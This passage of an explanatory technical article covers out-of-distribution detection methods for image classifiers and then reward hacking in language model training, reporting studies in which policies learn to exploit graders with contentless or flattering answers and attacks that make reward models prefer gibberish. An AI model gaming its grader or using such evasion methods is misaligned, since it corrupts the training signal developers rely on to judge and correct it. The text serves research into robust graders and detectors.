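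Results on photographs were much weaker. With CIFAR-10 as the valid classes and unfamiliar objects from CIFAR-100 as outsiders, the best version accepted and correctly labelled only 43.3% of valid images while wrongly accepting 1% of outsiders.

None of these out-of-class inputs had been modified. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) attacked a network trained in a very similar way, with the same target of even probabilities. The network gave low confidence to a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. They then searched for the most damaging change of at most 0.01 per pixel, and the network gave the altered photograph high confidence.

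### Guaranteeing low confidence around an outsider

Hein and colleagues proposed running the attack during training and lowering the network's confidence on the images it finds. This is adversarial training applied to images that belong to no class. It can fail because the training attack may miss images that a better attack finds. Bitterwolf and colleagues later replaced the search with a calculation that covers every image within the allowed perturbation. They call the method GOOD, for "guaranteed out-of-distribution detection".

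The calculation follows a range of values through the network instead of a single image. If every pixel may change by $\epsilon$, each pixel has a lowest value $\underline{z}_0 = x - \epsilon$ and a highest value $\overline{z}_0 = x + \epsilon$. Write $W^+$ for a layer's weights with the negative ones set to zero, and $W^-$ for the weights with the positive ones set to zero. The limits for the next layer are then

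$$\overline{z}_k = \sigma\left(W^+ \overline{z}_{k-1} + W^- \underline{z}_{k-1} + b\right), \qquad \underline{z}_k = \sigma\left(W^+ \underline{z}_{k-1} + W^- \overline{z}_{k-1} + b\right)$$

where $b$ holds the constants and $\sigma$ is the ReLU. A unit's output is highest when the inputs with positive weights are at their maximum and those with negative weights are at their minimum.

Suppose two pixels have the values 0.5 and 0.4, and each may change by up to 0.1. A unit with weights 2 and −3 receives at most $2 \times 0.6 - 3 \times 0.3 = 0.3$ and at least $2 \times 0.4 - 3 \times 0.5 = -0.7$. After the ReLU, its output lies between 0 and 0.3. If the unit also added a constant of −0.5 to its input, the highest input would be −0.2, so it would output zero for every permitted image.

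At the final layer the same arithmetic gives an upper limit $U_{kl}$ on how far the logit for class $k$ can lead the logit for class $l$. The confidence then has a limit that holds for every image in the neighbourhood:

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \max_k \, p_k(x') \; \leq \; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-U_{kl}}}$$

If no logit can exceed another by more than 0.97, the limit is $1/(1 + 9e^{-0.97})$, or about 22.7%, which is what Bitterwolf and colleagues guarantee for the chimpanzee at a budget of 0.01. The limit is never too low, but it can be higher than any confidence the network gives, because the calculation lets every unit reach its extreme value even when no single image would produce all these extremes.

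A linear classifier could not meet such a guarantee and still be useful. In a two-class example with 784 weights of equal size and an outsider whose score is zero, keeping the confidence below 60% for all changes of up to 0.3 per pixel requires weights no larger than about 0.0017. No valid image can then score above 1.35, so even a perfect 9 would get at most 79% confidence. A network with ReLUs can avoid this conflict, because units that respond strongly to digits can stay off for all inputs near an outsider.

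Training minimises the ordinary loss on valid images together with a function of the largest $U_{kl}$ for each outsider. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 50 million images from a collection of tiny photographs as outsiders, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. They report almost no loss of accuracy on valid images. The digit classifier also separated letters from digits very well, although it had not been trained on letters.

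The guarantee covers only the neighbourhood of the image it was calculated for. A defender can run the calculation on any new image, but can't be sure beforehand that the result will be low. Even if it were low for all 50 million training outsiders, their neighbourhoods at a budget of 0.3 would fill less than one part in $10^{166}$ of the space of MNIST images, and an attacker with no limit on the size of the changes can search the rest.

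Some outsiders can't have a low confidence limit. If a real digit lies within 0.3 per pixel of an outsider, low confidence throughout the neighbourhood would mean low confidence on that digit too. Photographs pose the same problem, because some of the tiny ones show CIFAR-10 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also trained versions aiming for the guarantee only on the easiest part of each batch, such as 80%, and for ordinary low confidence on the rest. The chimpanzee figure comes from a network of this kind. GOOD's guarantee also doesn't cover altered digits, so in-domain attacks require a separate defence.

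### Sampling digits and sampling everything else

All the defences so far depend on a sample of non-digits, which is less useful than a sample of digits. If a classifier rejects all of 10,000 noise images, the defender can be 95% sure that it would accept fewer than about three in 10,000 further images from the same source, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. That bound doesn't cover non-digits from other sources. The same reasoning works for accuracy on digits, since future digits will be much like those in the test set.

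Teaching a classifier to reject non-digits does not work against an attacker, who can use a different source of non-digits from the one the defender sampled and can search for the rare ones that the classifier still accepts. If it accepts three in 10,000, finding one by drawing images at random would take over 3,000 attempts on average, while a search that follows the gradient may need only a few dozen steps.

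An in-domain attacker also searches for exceptions, but has to start from a readable digit, and the training set contains thousands of similar ones. The defender can therefore apply adversarial training to neighbourhoods much like the one the attacker will use. For an out-of-domain attack, the defender has to guess the starting point. For example, Sehwag and colleagues' background class protected well against images from the photograph collection used to train it, but much less well against images from another collection.

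Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier to reject letters also protected it against photographs, but training it to reject photographs did not protect it against letters. Letters are made of the same strokes as digits, so a network has to learn finer distinctions to reject them. Roos's averaged and shuffled digits may have worked better than noise for the same reason.

This suggests training the classifier on non-digits that differ only slightly from digits, in every possible way. But a 784-pixel image can stop being a digit in an enormous number of ways, from a missing stroke to an extra one. Generating all these cases with correct labels would already require a good description of what a digit is. Other defences try to learn that description from the digits alone.

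### Distance from the known classes

Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, observed that a real image raises the logits of several related classes. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also gets fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales. An attack that maximises the probability of "hammerhead" need not reproduce this pattern, and can even raise the probability by lowering the other logits. Their method, OpenMax, therefore checks all the logits instead of only the highest.

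The method needs no retraining. For each class $j$, the defender averages the logits of the correctly classified training images of that class to get $\mu_j$. The defender then measures the distance from each of these images' logits to $\mu_j$ and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve $F_j(d)$ is near 0 for ordinary distances and approaches 1 for distances larger than those of almost all the training images.

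For a new image with logits $v_j$, OpenMax looks at the $m$ highest-scoring classes. It moves part of each one's logit to a new "unknown" class with index 0:

$$\omega_j = 1 - \frac{m-i}{m} F_j(d_j), \qquad \hat{v}_j = \omega_j v_j, \qquad \hat{v}_0 = \sum_j v_j (1 - \omega_j)$$

Here $i$ is the rank of class $j$, starting from 1, and $d_j$ is the distance between the image's logits and $\mu_j$. Softmax then runs over all the classes including the unknown one. The system rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The printed algorithm has $1 - F_j$ where the accompanying description requires $F_j$. Taken literally, it would reject typical images and accept distant ones.)

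Suppose the digit classifier from the start gives a logit of 9 to the digit 7, 4 to the digit 9 and 0 to the rest, and $m$ is 10. If the image is a typical 7 and its distances count as ordinary, OpenMax leaves the logits unchanged and the confidence stays at 99.2%. If the logits are far from the typical lists for both 7 and 9, OpenMax moves 8.1 from the logit for 7 and 3.2 from the logit for 9 to the unknown class, which then has a logit of 11.3 and a probability of about 99.98%.

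Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs of classes outside AlexNet's training set and 15,000 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. Across all 80,000 images, OpenMax handled 3,450 more correctly than a softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Bendale and Boult plot a separate curve for the fooling images, which shows a clear advantage for OpenMax, but they give no rate. In one example, softmax gave a fooling image for "baseball" a probability of 1.0 and OpenMax gave it 0.00, while both gave a real baseball 0.94.

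The fooling images came from attacks on AlexNet without OpenMax, so the searches did not favour a realistic set of logits. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that an attacker could try to match the other 999 scores as well, and hope that an image meeting all these conditions would look like the target to people. A linear digit classifier gives little reason for that hope. Fixing all ten logits imposes ten equations on 784 pixels, which leaves at least 774 independent directions in which the image can change without affecting any logit, apart from the limits on pixel values. An attacker could start with a real 7 and move along these directions until it was no longer readable, while OpenMax received the same logits throughout. A deep digit classifier also reduces 784 numbers to ten, though not linearly.

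Bendale and Boult expect the method to fail on altered images when the original and target classes are similar, such as two kinds of shark, because the two classes' typical lists are then nearly the same, but they did not test this. An example with digits would be a 4 altered to be classified as a 9.

Other detectors measure distance in an earlier layer, where the network has more numbers to compare. A Mahalanobis detector uses

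$$M(x) = \min_c \; (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu_c$ its average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features within classes. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more if real images seldom vary in that direction. The detector rejects an image if $M(x)$ is too large.

An attack that only raises the target's probability is not optimized to keep $M(x)$ small, so the detector may reject an image that a confidence threshold would accept.

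An attacker who knows about the detector can instead minimise a sum of the two quantities that matter:

$$L(x', t) + \beta \, M(x')$$

The first term of the attacker's objective pushes the classifier towards the chosen label, and the second pulls the input's features towards those of a real class. Backpropagation gives the gradient of both, so the attacker can use the detector's formula to get past it. A high detection rate against attacks that ignore the detector is therefore weak evidence that it will catch an attacker who knows about it.

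### Asking how well each digit explains the image

An image that doesn't match a real 7 can still produce a matching list of features, because the network discards most of the image while computing them. Schott and colleagues' method, "analysis by synthesis" (ABS), compares the image itself, pixel by pixel, with the best attempt at drawing it as each digit.

They trained ten separate generative models, one on the 0s, one on the 1s and so on. Each is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to draw images from a short list of numbers $z$. To classify an image, ABS searches each model for the $z$ whose drawing $G_c(z)$ fits best, and calculates

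$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \lVert G_c(z) - x \rVert_2^2 - R_c(z) \right] + C$$

The first term penalises the difference between the drawing and the image. $R_c(z)$ penalises lists $z$ that are unusual for the model, and $C$ is a constant. The result approximates a lower bound on $\log p(x \mid c)$, the log-likelihood of the image among examples of the digit $c$. By Bayes' rule, if all ten digits are equally common, the digit with the highest likelihood is the most probable.

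A plain comparison of likelihoods would still give high confidence to static that fits one digit slightly less badly than the others. Schott and colleagues prevent this with a constant $\eta$:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{a \ell_c(x)} + \eta}{\sum_{k=0}^{9} \left(e^{a \ell_k(x)} + \eta\right)}$$

where $a$ is a scale that they fit to the data. When every exponential is tiny compared with $\eta$, all ten probabilities approach 10%. For a confidence of 90%, the target's exponential must be at least 80 times $\eta$. They chose $\eta$ so that the median test digit gets a confidence of 0.9, so an attacker's image has to fit some drawing of the target roughly as well as a typical handwritten digit does. The constant did not help ordinary convolutional networks, but in ABS a large distance from every drawing forces all ten scores down.

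The test on non-digits started from random noise and raised the probability of a fixed digit by gradient ascent until it reached 90%. An ordinary network and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network both gave high confidence to unrecognisable images, but ABS did not. The published comparison shows only images for the digit 1 and gives no success rates. ABS also finds each $z$ by a search, so an attacker cannot calculate exact gradients through it. Schott and colleagues concede that this may give ABS an unfair advantage.

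The formula makes the result more credible than a failed attack alone would, because no attack can find a high score for an image that is far from every drawing. It is still unknown whether all the drawings are digits. If one of the models can draw a smudge from a fairly ordinary $z$, a picture of that smudge will get high confidence.

ABS also resists some in-domain attacks. The next table gives accuracy on MNIST after the most effective of many attacks on each image. "Binary ABS" first turns every pixel black or white.

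| Change allowed | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| $L_2$ distance of 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| $L_\infty$ distance of 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network does well only for the distance used in its training. ABS, by contrast, is weak against changes spread across every pixel. It judges fit by $L_2$ distance, and changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an $L_2$ distance of 8.4, far more than it can tolerate. Schott and colleagues also tried an attack designed for ABS, which moves the image towards the best-fitting drawing of a wrong digit. Many of the smallest changes that fooled ABS produced images that people could read as either digit, so in those cases the attacker had to partly draw the target digit.

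ABS needs a lot of computation. For each of the ten digits, it tries 8,000 random lists $z$ and then improves the best one with 50 gradient steps, so it generates more than 80,000 images to classify one. The method also depends on models that generate good images of each class, which is much harder for photographs than for digits. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, ABS was only 54% accurate on unaltered images.

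## Optimising against a learned score

Someone deliberately built each of the fooling inputs described so far, but training a language model can produce similar inputs without an attacker. Developers often train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will approve of, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This adjustment searches for high-scoring answers, and nothing in the score keeps the search near the answers that people rated. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, therefore worry more about the out-of-domain attack than about altered digits.

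### Reward models as classifiers

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$. People have marked one answer, $y_w$, as better than the other, $y_\ell$. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the usual loss as

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(R_\theta(x, y_w) - R_\theta(x, y_\ell)\right)\right]$$

where $R_\theta$ is the score and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. The reward model is in effect a two-class classifier of pairs: a lead of 2.2 points means a 90% probability that people prefer the first answer. As with softmax, only differences matter, so no particular score means "this is not an answer". The loss also covers only the answers in the dataset, just as a digit classifier's loss covers only digits.

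Developers can also use an existing language model as the grader. In the basic method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, they give the model judging instructions, a question and two answers, and ask which answer is better. For questions with a known solution, the grader often receives one answer and a reference solution, and outputs only whether they match.

### When the search leaves the rated examples

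Suppose a network scores photographs by how much they look like a dog. The highest-scoring photograph in a large collection will probably show a dog. But if a search changes the pixels until the score stops rising, the result may be a picture crowded with fragments of dogs, which the people who labelled the photographs would not call a good picture of a dog. If the network scores plans, the same kind of search may return a plan that people would immediately reject.

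*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal. Here, the goal is an image that people read as a 7, and the proxy is the classifier's score for 7. Choosing the highest-scoring image from a set of real digits causes only what the paper calls a regressional effect. The image is probably a 7, but not as good a 7 as its score suggests, because choosing by score also favours images that the classifier happens to overrate.

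A search over all possible images causes an extremal effect, which means that it reaches images where the old relationship between the score and the digit no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible reasons. The learned rule may be too simple and only approximately right where there were data, like a linear score that keeps rising after the image stops looking like a digit. Or the rule may be right for the data while a different relationship holds elsewhere. For example, ink on the left separates 8s from 3s, but it isn't evidence of either digit in an image that shows neither.

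They treat adversarial effects separately because these involve another agent with its own goals. But they include among these effects a case in which a regulator gives an agent the proxy as its goal, and the agent's search then causes an extremal effect. Training a language model on a reward model's score is close to this case, even though nobody intends any harm.

Designers could try to guard against such errors by having the system treat its labels as evidence about the category rather than as its definition. If most training photographs of dumbbells also show an arm, the classifier would track the metal and the arm separately and flag any picture that contained only one of them. This is a form of rejecting inputs unlike the training data, and it has the same difficulty, because the system already needs some information about how people distinguish one thing from another to split a category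 into the right parts.

The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* applies this reasoning to powerful AI, arguing that a function that correctly judges nearly all natural inputs is still unsafe for guiding an enormous search over unnatural ones. It quotes a 2018 exchange between alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about whether better training could solve this. Yudkowsky expected learned functions to keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, however much computing power developers used. Christiano guessed that, with enough data, adversarial training would probably make a large enough network withstand adversarial perturbations.

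The essay tentatively favours Christiano's view, citing work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which attacks on robust classifiers also changed what people saw. But those attacks moved photographs by an $L_2$ distance of at most 30, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The evidence therefore concerns images close to real photographs, while the worry is about searches that go further away. One commenter objected that adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may do and correct labels for the results, and that neither is available if the search covers everything an AI could do in the world.

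### The KL penalty as a budget

The main counter-argument is that training usually does keep the search close to familiar answers. Developers subtract a penalty when the model under training, called the policy and written $\pi$, departs from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same model before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[R(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

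The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model seldom gives. A larger $\beta$ acts like a smaller perturbation budget. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

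An answer with zero probability under the reference model therefore keeps zero probability, however high its score. An answer with low probability under the reference model stays unlikely unless its score is far above the others. To this extent, the penalty restricts the search as a distance ball does.

A ball around a digit, however, sets a hard limit on how far the image can change, while a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any output to which the reference model gives some probability. The penalty is also averaged over prompts, so the policy can behave normally on 99% of them and very strangely on the rest. The ball surrounds an image that people have already read as a 4, whereas some of the reference model's own answers are bad.

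The most important difference is that a ball limits how far the result may be from a valid example, whereas KL divergence depends on how often the reference model gives an answer, and a worthless answer can be fairly common. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, sampled 174,760 answers to maths problems from a small language model, and 19 of them contained only filler, of various kinds. If the rate were the same for every problem, a policy that gave only such answers would have a divergence of $\ln(174{,}760/19) \approx 9.1$. A policy that always gave one particular 300-word correct solution could easily have a higher divergence, since the reference model would rarely choose exactly those words.

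### Contentless answers that graders accept

Optimising a learned score can go too far. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true quality falls predictably as a policy moves away from its starting point. Researchers have since studied answers with no content.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem by accident while training a policy with a language model as the grader. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had learned to give only a short phrase that introduces a solution, which the grader accepted.

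They then tested ten answers with no content (punctuation, a blank or an introductory phrase) on a range of graders and five sets of reasoning questions. Each grader also received a reference solution, so accepting any of these answers was an error. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one answer on any one set.

| Grader | Average acceptance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
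| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to check answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with contentless examples added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

For the last row, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 graded answers. The grader retrained on this data agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary answers as often as the grader trained without the additions. However, most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary fine-tuning, and the ten test answers resemble the added examples. A search might still find other answers that fool the grader, just as searches found new fooling images after researchers gave image classifiers an extra class for such images.

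These graders are now old, and newer ones vary in how easily they are fooled. Lyu and colleagues tested two graders from 2026 with 14 contentless answers on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each answer on at most 1.5% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one answer on 84.7% of them, but almost never accepted any of the other 13.

A fixed test also does not show which of a grader's flaws a policy will learn to exploit during training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small grader so that it accepted 62% of a set of difficult correct answers, up from 49%. A policy trained with this grader learned to exploit it, and its best average score on maths tests was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original grader. Graders that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool.

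Lyu and colleagues explain part of this. Training can reinforce a contentless answer only if the policy tries it and the grader accepts it, so they multiply the two rates by the number of answers in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting policy gives the answer, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the grader accepts it. If the policy gives an answer 2% of the time and the grader accepts it half the time, that answer earns about 2.6 undeserved rewards in a step of 256 answers.

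On its own, the policy produced contentless answers too rarely for training to reinforce them. Three runs of 300 steps against the most easily fooled grader led to no exploitation, even without a KL penalty. Lyu and colleagues therefore inserted contentless answers into the policy's earlier training data. The policy then exploited the grader in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. In all 12, it began with the answer that had the highest exposure, while in only six did it begin with the answer that the grader accepted most often. The policy did not exploit the grader on easier problems, probably because an accepted empty answer stands out less when most genuine attempts also earn a reward.

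These short runs with a small policy show that the starting policy limits the search even without a penalty, though they can't show what a larger system would find. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed most of that limit. They trained a language model to raise a reward model's score, but replaced each token it wrote with a different one before the reward model scored the text. The language model could keep writing as usual while the reward model scored gibberish.

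The target was a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. Answers written by GPT-5 scored an average of 17.48 points. Gibberish from one version of the attack averaged 33.64 and outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt 97.6% of the time. Gibberish from another version averaged 43.78 and outscored it every time. If the scores follow the preference formula above, a lead of 16 points corresponds to a predicted probability above 99.9999% that people would prefer the gibberish. Zhang and colleagues proposed retraining on such examples but did not test this.

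They had switched off the KL penalty, which would have mattered here. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of 16.16 points multiplies the odds of an answer by about ten million. But the gibberish was up to 2,048 tokens long. Even if the reference model gave every token a probability of one half, a text of that length would have a probability of about $10^{-616}$, and $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.01 before it could compete with ordinary answers. The penalty therefore defends well against long gibberish but much less well against a short empty phrase.

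### How well the digit comparison fits

A contentless answer is the counterpart of a non-digit, since people recognise at once that it answers nothing. But a yes-or-no grader can correctly label such an answer "no", whereas a ten-digit classifier has no correct label for a non-digit, so the grader's error is harder to excuse and easier to train against. Another difference is that random noise is often classified as a digit, while random tokens averaged −3.42 points in Zhang and colleagues' test and never beat a GPT-5 answer.

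Adding a little flattery to a good answer is the counterpart of perturbing a digit, since it raises the score without making the answer more useful. Bukharin and colleagues roughly compare altering existing answers with searching for new ones that the target reward model overrates, using a second reward model in place of human judgment. Replacing words with synonyms fooled the target on 18.8% of test prompts, and changing the style never did. A policy trained to find overrated answers succeeded on 100%. On real reward models, it found answers without punctuation and answers with random text in the middle.

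The two rewording methods were designed for older classifiers, so a better method might do more damage. Still, the result is the reverse of that for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and MNIST digits, where the outsiders were hard to use. After two rounds of retraining, each adding about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad ones, the attack stopped working. Policies could then train against the new reward model for three times as long before their answers visibly deteriorated.

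Flattery is harder to confine to small changes than a perturbation is, because there is no fixed limit on how far a reply can move from a good answer. A slight exaggeration can grow until the answer is no longer good. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained against a small grader produced excessively polite replies, needless agreement and implausibly long monologues. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of this but led to other tricks.

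The comparison is weakest where it relies on human judgment. Almost everyone agrees on what a clear 4 is, regardless of how a classifier labels it. Human approval is a less independent check on a reward model, because raters may themselves prefer longer or more flattering answers, and the reward model then learns that preference correctly. Developers can spot an empty answer by reading it, but they may miss flattery that they like.
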